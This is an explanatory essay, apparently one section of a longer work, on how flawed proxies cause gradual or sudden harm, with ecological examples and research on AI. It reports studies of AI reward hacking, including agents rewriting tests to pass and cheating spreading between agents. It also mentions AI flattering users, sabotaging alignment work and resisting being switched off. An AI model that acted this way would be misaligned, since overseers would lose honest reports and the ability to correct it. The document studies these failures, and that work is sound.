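Scarcity normally makes a resource more expensive, which encourages people to use less of it or switch to something else. EcoResilience Initiative expects this to prevent disaster, since most resources have alternatives that cost only moderately more. For instance, farms that have drained an aquifer could waste less water, and cities could recycle water or desalinate seawater.

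Kulveit and colleagues point out that high prices direct a resource to whoever will pay the most, and in an automated economy that might not be people. AI-run companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities could become unaffordable even while total output grew. High prices would still lead to substitution, but part of it would be machines replacing people as users of the land.

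But prices would make the harm less sudden. If a family spends 20% of its income on food, and competition for land raises food prices by 10% a year while the family's income rises by 2%, food will take half of its income after 12 years and all of it after 21. A poorer family that already spends half its income on food would be spending all of it after nine years. Both families would see the trouble coming, and they would run out of money at different times. The objection is therefore stronger against a sudden catastrophe than against a slow one.

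Whether people could afford food also depends on where their income comes from. According to the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people who own shares in the automated companies would grow rich along with them and could keep up with food prices, but people who had lived on wages could not unless governments redistributed the money.

Prices don't protect a resource that nobody pays for. People don't buy the oxygen they breathe, so companies could use it up without paying more. A government would have to tax or limit its use.

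### Early correction

People might also fix bad proxies before the harm becomes serious. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual risk leaves time to understand the problem and respond, probably with the help of powerful AI. It also argues that AI systems are unlikely to stay mildly misaligned for long, because millions of them would be working on alignment. They would either make progress or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is the more familiar danger of an AI takeover.

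Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, imagine a largely passive public. He argues that both papers describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He thinks anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. If so, conflict over AI might cause sudden harm before AI itself does.

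Jedlička's criticism is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh's graph of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make both less effective. Jedlička himself warns that past success at self-correction may reflect survivorship bias, because only societies that corrected themselves survive as examples.

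Correction works only if it is fast enough. Suppose AI causes 10 new disruptions a year, society resolves a fixed share of the outstanding ones each year, and it collapses if more than 60 are outstanding. If it resolves 20% a year, the number settles at 10/0.2, or 50. If the share then falls to 17%, the number settles at 59, just below the limit. If it falls to 15% instead, the number rises from 50 towards 67 and passes 60 after about six years. A slightly slower response can therefore cause collapse, even if disruptions never become more frequent.

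Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such a weakening. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Christiano adds that voters and officials may not see the need to act, because the system has learned to produce an appearance of prosperity.

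*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version of gradual disempowerment that its own objections don't rule out. Many companies compete to sell AI systems, and customers come to prefer the ones that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some people still choose truthful systems, but the rest treat their warnings as attacks. People have the time and tools to correct course but choose not to.

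The timing of the harm also matters because people may not act until they feel a loss, as with the aquifer. In relative disempowerment, people may lose the ability to change course before anything feels wrong. In the production web, they reach agreement only after they have lost the means to act.

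## How can a break in the gap be told from a steep response to it?

In the AI scenarios, harm can come suddenly because machines start to behave differently or because steady drift reaches a limit. We can't tell which happened from a record of the harm alone, however long or precise, just as we couldn't tell apart the two gaps that did identical harm over eighty years.

Let *h(t)* be any record in which harm never falls. One explanation is that each unit of gap does one point of harm and the gap rose exactly as the harm did:

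*g(t) = h(t)* and *D(g) = g*

Another is that the gap grew by one unit a year and the damage function has the shape of the record:

*g(t) = t* and *D(g) = h(g)*

Both explanations give *D(g(t)) = h(t)*, so both fit perfectly. Infinitely many others do too. For any gap that keeps growing, if *t(g)* is the year in which it reaches size *g*, the damage function *D(g) = h(t(g))* reproduces the same harm.

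Suppose drilling for tests has lowered pupils' welfare by a total of 2 points by year 10, 4 by year 20 and 60 by year 22. Perhaps each weekly hour of drill lowers welfare by ten points, and schools had added 12 minutes a week by year 10, 24 minutes by year 20 and six hours by year 22. Or perhaps schools added six minutes to the weekly drill every year and the harm rises steeply after two hours, so the last 12 minutes lowered welfare by 56 points. If drill jumped, officials should find out why schools added more than five hours in two years. If the harm rises steeply after two hours, cutting 12 minutes would undo nearly all of it.

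*Early warning signals* (2013), a review of research on ecological collapse, notes that a system can also change abruptly without a tipping point, because of a large outside shock or random events inside the system. It adds that researchers may struggle to tell the random events from a tipping point.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to measure the gap in its own units, separately from the harm, and plot harm against the gap instead of against time. If the gap jumped and the plot is a straight line, the sudden harm came from a break in the gap. If the gap grew steadily and the plot bends upwards, the harm came from a steep response.

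Wildlife records contain examples of both. One species of krill off California becomes abundant when a pattern of Pacific sea temperatures switches to its warm phase, and scarce when it switches back. The krill's numbers change abruptly, but only in proportion to the temperature pattern. The breeding numbers of Adélie penguins near Anvers Island in Antarctica hardly responded to the length of the sea-ice season until 1993, but followed it closely afterward.

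Few studies have the data for such a plot. Mac Nally (2014) reviewed reports of changed ecosystems and found that most of the changes were not stark. Only eight studies gave some evidence of a stark change, and many compared different places instead of following one place through time. To link a stark change to a pressure, researchers need records of both over the same years.

Where the gap is hard to measure, researchers can compare places that have the same gap but different buffers. Suppose three farming districts pump the same amount of water. Pumping above the refill rate may have grown by 2 units a year from year 0, or stayed at zero until year 5 and then jumped to 20 units a year.

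| Water stored in the aquifer | First shortfall if pumping grew steadily | First shortfall if pumping jumped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts in year 0, grows by 2 a year | 20 units in year 5 |
| 100 units | 20 units in year 10 | 20 units in year 10 |
| 400 units | 40 units in year 20 | 20 units in year 25 |

The district with 100 units has the same first shortfall in the same year under both histories, but the histories can be told apart in the district with no aquifer, where the shortfall always equals the excess pumping. For acid rain, lakes with poorly buffered soils can serve the same purpose, since they respond decades before their better-protected neighbours. However, places with different buffers usually differ in other ways too, such as the crops they grow, which weakens the comparison.

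Changing the buffer in a single place avoids that problem. If pumping grows steadily and someone adds 44 units to the 100-unit aquifer in year 5, the shortfall should arrive in year 12 instead of year 10. If crops still fail in year 10, the cause is something other than the aquifer running out, perhaps broken pumps. A delay would not show how pumping had grown, though. If it had jumped to 20 units a year, the extra water would also have lasted about two years, so someone would still need to read the meters.

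Experimenters who train AI systems are in a better position than ecologists because they can record what a system does at every step and repeat the training with one thing changed.

### The car that would not merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. They used four simulated settings and nine flawed proxies, and varied the size of the neural networks that controlled the agents.

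In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. An agent controls the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slows the traffic. Agents with larger networks keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Traffic on the highway then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the average commute gets much longer because the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

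The proxy favours stopping cars on the ramp because the highway cars outnumber them. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when one more arrives on the ramp. If it merges and slows all 21 to an average of 18, the proxy score is 18. If it stops on the ramp instead, the score is 20 × 20/21, or about 19.

The time cars spend stopped on the ramp is a natural measure of the gap. That time rises sharply when the agent changes its strategy, but each extra minute still delays the passenger by about a minute. The sudden drop in true reward is therefore a break in the gap, and the damage function stays close to a straight line. There is no buffer, since the delay begins as soon as the car stops.

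Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions and found them with four of the nine proxies. With a fifth, in a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true reward fell without a sharp shift. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the patient's risk but raised the cost. With the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward.

These transitions occur between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they would become sudden events in time only if a developer kept replacing one agent with a larger one. The experiment also illustrates how hard it is to choose a unit for the gap in advance. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. In the ramp example, two of their three measures ranked a bad agent above an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for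 guessing. Counting stationary cars would probably have worked better, but someone would have had to think of that measure beforehand.

### Smooth decline under a learned reward

In the same year, researchers at OpenAI found no jump when they optimised language models heavily against a flawed reward. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model against its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how quality changes as this optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges and supplied the data for training smaller proxy models.

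They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

*R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

They also tried best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then followed

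*R(d) = d(α − βd)*

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-*n* score rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls to 1.9 at *d* = 7.5 and to zero at *d* = 10. The decline speeds up, but there is no sudden drop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

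Under reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew at a roughly steady pace and the quality of the answers declined gradually over training too. But KL is an imperfect measure of the gap. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, targeted change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially, while a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

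The two experiments may differ because an agent on a ramp can only merge or not merge, while an answer to a prompt can become slightly too long or slightly too flattering. Gao and colleagues also averaged over many different prompts, which would probably smooth out sudden declines on individual prompts, as averaging does with losses across a town whose roofs differ in strength.

Later work supports a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in *d* fits about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

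*√min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks making answers worse. More data moves this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

### What happens when models can tamper with the tests?

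More recent studies examine language models that learn to write code and can earn rewards by exploiting the tests. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of hacking from the exaggeration of surface features such as length. A model can lengthen its answers gradually, but any one answer either tampers with a test or doesn't.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the share of attempts that cheated at each step of 325 training runs. This share measures the gap in its own units. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the attempts cheated. A model that cheated more often before training could reach onset later than one that hardly cheated, and onset varied even between runs with identical settings.

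The date was still fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a small model and used it to forecast the median onset for eight new training set-ups with a larger model. The forecasts had an average error of 11.3%, while estimates from five actual runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%.

Cheating can take over quickly because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Suppose 0.1% of attempts cheat at first, and each training step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.2. The share reaches 1% after 13 steps, 10% after 26, 50% after 38 and 90% after 50. The multiplier stays the same throughout, but most of the cheating appears in the second half of the run. The share of bad answers is a sensible unit for this gap because it measures how often users will receive one.

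A change of method can also make the gap widen faster. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried and failed to rewrite the tests until about step 10, then mostly solved the problems honestly. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and successful cheating dominated the rest of the training. Two models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. As with the cars that stopped on the ramp, the behaviour changed, in this case within a single training run.

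The evidence on model size is less consistent than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a "threshold-like pattern", with a hacking rate of 8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45–50% in models with 7 to 8 billion. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones, found that the difference was smaller among stronger models, though it never disappeared. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more problems honestly, and its training affects which it does. I don't think these results show that models generally start to cheat at a particular size.

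Cheating can also persist once a model has discovered it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find an exploit, and after using one they cheated much more often than average. Part of the increase may come from selection, because a model that cheats once in a run was likely more inclined to cheat in that run anyway.

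### Cheating that spreads between agents

An experimenter who decides which agents see a cheat avoids the selection problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

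Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submitted code, and an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At those rates, about 15 agents in a team of 16 would cheat if they all saw an accepted cheat, and fewer than one on average if they all saw only honest work.

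The gap here is the number of submissions that cheat. It can jump within one round of work, even though the models and their instructions stay the same and each cheat does no more harm than before. If the team submits 16 programs a day and reviewers can repair two a day, such a jump would take the reviewers from having time to spare to falling 13 programs further behind every day.

Seeing a single accepted cheat accounted for most of the effect on cheating. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats they could see.

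| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is high partly because these teams' instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence.

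Cheats still influenced other agents after being rejected. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied the behaviour. Someone who counted only accepted cheats would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Cheating spread more gradually through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. No submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. All of the agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem, but cheating can carry over in some conditions. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation.

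The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore show that the gap can jump in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

An AI system's score can change suddenly without a sudden change in the system. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities" in language models, where small models failed completely at a task and larger ones abruptly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers.

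Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting everything right is

*p^L*

For a task with 100 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Average mistakes | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A small improvement in a model's success rate per step, from 95% to 99%, raises its success rate about sixtyfold on a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row. If the model's error rate per step starts at 5% and halves every year, its success rates on that task in successive years are 0.6%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. On a ten-step task they are 60%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 97%, so the same progress looks sudden on long tasks and gradual on short ones.

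*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the more general case, in which a benchmark reports only whether a model's underlying score exceeds a threshold. The underlying score can then rise smoothly while the reported result jumps from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the improvement became smooth. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model preferred the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they used a score based on the probability the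 model gave each option.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that misunderstands a task may get many steps wrong at once, and one that checks its work can recover. If a model with 99% reliability per step catches and corrects half its mistakes, its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 61%.

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On eight of twelve sets of tasks, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, made up of school and professional exams and mathematics problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to a threshold of about 2.2. On the two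 exam sets, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marks with continuous scores. Once the loss fell below the threshold, performance improved gradually instead of jumping from failure to mastery.

Chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated training with different random starting points and found that the results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see a jump because the larger model happened to land in the better cluster.

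Jumps are harder to find across large numbers of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of two public leaderboards with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of their twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that the original reports described. But pooling thousands of different models could hide sudden changes in individual ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous measures during single training runs.

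This objection doesn't apply to the stopped cars on the ramp, because commute time is a continuous measure and the agent visibly does something different. The date of onset in *SimHack* has to be read more carefully. It marks when cheating passes 50%, and any curve that rises past 50%, however slowly, has such a date. Judging how sudden the change was requires comparing the share of cheating before and after it.

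Even when an all-or-nothing score creates the jump, the harm can be real. An essay with one wrong word in a hundred is still useful, so counting it as a failure exaggerates the problem. But an AI-run attack on a power grid that needs 100 correct steps does nothing if it fails at step 60, and may cut off a city's power if it succeeds. The attacker's skill could improve steadily for years while the chance of a blackout rose from under 1% to 90%. In that case the all-or-nothing score matches the damage, and the harm is sudden because the response is steep.

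## Can sudden harm be seen coming and prevented?

A simple safeguard, which Neth discusses under the name "chill optimization", is to pursue the best proxy people can think of, stop when welfare begins to fall, and look for a better proxy before starting again. People only need to know whether welfare is rising or falling, not how high it is.

The rule works well when harm shows up straight away. In the recommender example, welfare peaks at 20 points in year 6. Someone who measured welfare every year would see it fall to 19.9 in year 7 and could stop with almost nothing lost.

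Neth gives several reasons why the rule might fail. If welfare depends on things nobody can measure, people may not know whether it is rising or falling. Welfare may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while pursuing the proxy still does good. An AI system might resist being switched off. Finally, the effects of pursuing a proxy may be delayed, and a buffer causes this kind of delay.

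Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy at regular intervals rather than waiting for welfare to fall. At each review, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the proxy. Sensitivity is the welfare gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommender example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and community well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first pair. All four sensitivities are equal in year 6. By year 8, sensitivity is 0.08 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second, so the proxy should reward diversity and well-being instead.

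The proposal guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between reviews. Suppose reviews are yearly and the system raises the measured attributes by 5 a year instead of 0.5. They would go from 2 to 7 before the first review, and welfare would already be 16, below its starting level of 17.6. If the optimiser can also waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

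Neth objects that this kind of updating requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on welfare. The designers left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it easily. Updating can also miss delayed harm. As long as the farmers' aquifer has water in it, one more unit of stored water adds nothing to this year's harvest. The sensitivity of present welfare to stored water is therefore zero until the aquifer runs dry, so reviewers would not add stored water to the proxy before then.

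### Acting on the harm or on the buffer

Suppose again that the aquifer holds 100 units and that pumping above the refill rate grows by 2 units a year, so the water runs out in year 10. Once people decide to act, they can cut pumping by 4 units a year.

If they wait for the first harm, they are 20 units short in year 10, and the shortfall takes five years to disappear. It averages 10 units a year over that time, so they lose 50 units. If they act when half the water is gone, shortly after year 7, they are pumping 14.1 units a year above refill. Ending this excess pumping takes three and a half years and uses 25 more units, so nobody goes short and a quarter of the water is left.

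"Stop when things get worse" leads to the first outcome, because the harvest keeps growing until year 10. To avoid harm, people have to start while they still have enough water to stop:

*water needed = (pumping above refill)² / (2 × yearly cut)*

This is the formula for a car's braking distance, with pumping above refill in place of speed and the yearly cut in place of braking force. In year 8, farmers pump 16 units more than the refill. If they cut pumping by 4 units a year, they will use 32 units of stored water before pumping falls to the refill rate, and they have 36. In year 9 they would need 40.5 units and have 19. They therefore have to start cutting by shortly after year 8, when a third of the water is left. If they could cut by only 1 unit a year, they would have to start with two-thirds left. If they can cut by 4 but need two years to agree on it, they have to begin talking shortly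 after year 6, with 62 units left.

The formula contains both a stock (the water left) and a flow (the pumping), and judging whether the store is safe requires both. A store of 36 units is safe if farmers pump 16 units a year above refill, but not if they pump 20 above it, because they would then need 50 units to stop overpumping. The official figures governments watch most closely, such as GDP, are usually flows.

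Inclusive wealth is an attempt to bring stocks into national accounts. Economists estimate a country's produced capital (such as roads and machines), human capital (mainly education and health) and natural capital (such as forests and farmland). They value each by its expected contribution to welfare, now and later, and add up the results. GDP counts the farmers' bigger harvests as growth, while inclusive wealth also subtracts the water they have used. The economist Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury reported that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled worldwide and human capital per person rose by about 13%, but natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Population growth alone would have lowered natural capital per person by about a quarter, so the total stock shrank by less than the per-person figure.

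The main difficulty is setting the prices. A unit of stored water is worth little if the aquifer will never run dry and a lot if it will be empty in three years. To price it correctly, accountants would have to know when harm will start and how steep it will be, which is what people hoped to learn from the accounts. A gain in one stock can also hide a loss in another when everything is added up. By year 5, farmers have used 25 units of water. If each unit counts as one point, new machinery worth 30 points would still make total wealth rise. Inclusive wealth is itself a proxy, and people need to know the physical quantity of a particular buffer, as well as the total, to see that buffer running out.

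### Systems that slow down before they tip

People don't always know which buffer to measure. Some researchers therefore look for signs of weakness in a system's ordinary ups and downs.

Near some tipping points, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks, which scientists call critical slowing down. When a storm clouds a healthy lake, the water soon clears. As nutrients push the lake towards its tipping point, the processes that clear it weaken, until at the tipping point they no longer restore it. As the lake nears that point, new storms arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so its murkiness varies more widely (higher variance) and each measurement is more like the one before (higher autocorrelation).

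If a lake recovers at a rate λ, a share α = *e*^(−λ) of any disturbance is left after a year. With one random shock a year, α is also the autocorrelation between one year and the next, and

*variance = σ² / (1 − α²)*

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The table applies this to the model lake that tips at a nutrient inflow of 0.66, with time in years and σ² = 1.

| Nutrient inflow | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance |
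|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.659 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 4.8 |

The warning signal is real, but it comes late. As the inflow rises from 0.3, the variance doesn't double until the inflow is 98% of the way to the tipping point. In the models reviewed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), slowing typically starts far from the tipping point, so other systems may give more notice.

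The review by Scheffer and colleagues made the idea widely known. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed the slowing. Autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, and in one recording the variance of a patient's brain activity increased minutes before an epileptic seizure. Scheffer and colleagues also explained how the method could go wrong. A rare extreme event can tip a system that is far from its tipping point, and records may be too short to reveal a trend. False alarms can come from chance or from a change in the shocks, such as stormier weather. Weaker forms of the same signals can also appear before a threshold that involves no collapse.

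*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested for warning signals in a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the signals accompany a shift than that they come in time to prevent one.

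### Missed and false alarms

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had applied early-warning or detection methods to real data. About 68% reported success, only 3% reported failure, and most of the rest reported mixed results. Dakos and colleagues warn against taking these figures at face value. Journals prefer positive results, some of the successes came from simple laboratory systems, and most studies looked back at systems already known to have tipped. Such studies can reveal tipping points that a method missed, but they can't measure how often it gives false alarms, because they leave out systems that never tipped.

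O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included both kinds. They used long plankton records from nine lakes and first worked out which had crossed a tipping point. Of the 18 lake-wide records (plant and animal plankton in each lake), only four had. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way. They then ran the warning methods on the data from before each transition and on the records without one. The table gives their central estimates for EWSNet, a machine-learning model they tried in two versions, and eigenMAF, an indicator that combines several kinds of plankton.

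| Method | Data | Tipping points missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 8% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 12% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 88% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 92% | 3% |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 38% | 51% |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 30% | 48% |

O'Brien and colleagues found eigenMAF to be the best all-round indicator, but it would be of little use to a lake manager. Suppose 10 lakes out of 100 are approaching a tipping point. With monthly data, eigenMAF would raise about 6 correct alarms and 46 false ones. A lake that set off an alarm would therefore have about a 12% chance of approaching a tipping point, compared with 10% for a lake picked at random.

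These results probably overestimate the methods' accuracy on the lakes that tipped, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in whichever way gave the most correct predictions for those lakes. But the results may also underestimate what the methods can do, because the researchers didn't adapt EWSNet to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so, and they call their classification of the lakes a best guess. The results are also very uncertain because so few lakes tipped.

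False alarms matter more if tipping points are rare. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis that rarely detected threshold responses in ecosystems. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never have a critical transition. The signals can also be reversed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes systems that recover faster as a transition approaches, so variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising.

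### Why a warning doesn't give a date

Even when a warning is correct, the timing remains uncertain. Researchers can estimate a date by measuring how fast recovery is slowing and extrapolating to the point where it stops, but the estimate depends on the kind of tipping point. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that recent studies of the Atlantic overturning circulation (the currents that carry warm water north), the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon assume a kind in which the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. In several simple models of the Atlantic circulation, the tipping point is of a different kind, and the recovery rate falls linearly with that distance.

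Suppose the pressure on a system grows steadily and its recovery rate has fallen from 1 to 0.7 in thirty years. The square-root rule gives a tipping point in year 59, and a straight line gives year 100. If the true rate in year 30 could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, the two methods together give dates from year 47 to year 150.

Lohmann adds that greenhouse gases are rising faster than the deep ocean can respond. The ocean may therefore lag far behind the state it is heading for, and it could tip without crossing the point where its present state becomes unstable. Forecasters also can't test their methods on past cases, because nobody has observed human emissions tipping these systems. Even if they time a warning perfectly, they might not know how bad the outcome will be. Simulations of Greenland have produced four stable states, including one in which only the northern ice survives and one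 in which only the southern ice does.

### Harm that gives no such signal

Critical slowing down requires a force that pulls the system back after a shock and that weakens over time. A buffer that is running out need not have one. While the aquifer has water, farmers can make up for a dry month by pumping more, so the harvest recovers as quickly in year 9 as in year 1. The water level shows no slowing recovery either. Once farmers pump more than rain supplies, it never recovers from a loss, so a leak of 5 units leaves the store 5 units lower whether it happens early or late. Someone looking for a change in the pattern of fluctuations would find none, although a gauge in the well would clearly show the danger.

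A fixed threshold can give just as little warning. Maize responds to each day's heat, so its response to a 28 °C day doesn't change as the climate warms toward 29 °C. The licensing office does give a warning, because its queue takes longer to clear after a busy spell as the office nears capacity. A manager could see this by recording those clearing times.

Researchers disagree about whether a slowing signal comes before tipping that happens because the pressure changes too fast for the system to keep up. Abrams and colleagues write that it does not, while Dakos and colleagues cite work suggesting that it could.

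Sudden harm is even harder to foresee in human institutions. Lade, Abrams and colleagues (2023) point out that these institutions mix social, economic and ecological parts, can change abruptly when policy does, and leave scattered data of uneven quality. But Silicon Valley Bank's losses were visible for months before it failed in the market value of its bonds, a direct measure of its buffer. A society that depends on automation could measure its own buffer by testing how long hospitals can run without automation, rather than waiting for their performance to fluctuate.

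### What each remedy changes

Because warnings are unreliable, it matters how much harm follows if nobody acts in time. The table compares changes to the aquifer example. In each row, people respond only at the first shortfall, then cut pumping by 4 units a year unless the row gives another figure.

| Change | First shortfall | Size at first | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | 20 | 50 |
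| Pumping grows half as fast | Year 14 | 14 | 25 |
| Aquifer twice as large | Year 14 | 28 | 100 |
| 10 more units of refill a year | Year 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Pumping can be cut by 10 a year | Year 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Aquifer twice as large, pumping grows twice as fast | Year 10 | 40 | 200 |

Slowing the gap's growth and enlarging the buffer each delay the harm by four years, but the total loss is four times as large with the bigger buffer. Slowing the gap also works without anyone knowing where the threshold is. The drawback is that people give up some of what the proxy brings them from the beginning, before any harm is visible. By year 10, the farmers would be pumping 10 units a year less than they otherwise would. If several districts share the aquifer, one that holds back alone makes the whole sacrifice while its neighbours drain the water anyway. Companies that slow down the use of AI while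 their competitors don't are in a similar position.

A larger buffer is easier to agree on because it lets people carry on as before. But it costs money to build and maintain, and people may respond to it by taking more risks. In the last row, farmers see twice as much water and expand twice as fast, so the extra years disappear and the loss is four times what it was with the original aquifer. A larger buffer works much better if people agree beforehand to act at a certain water level. With the larger aquifer and the original growth in pumping, farmers who started cutting at the halfway mark would begin in year 10, use another 50 units while stopping, and never run short.

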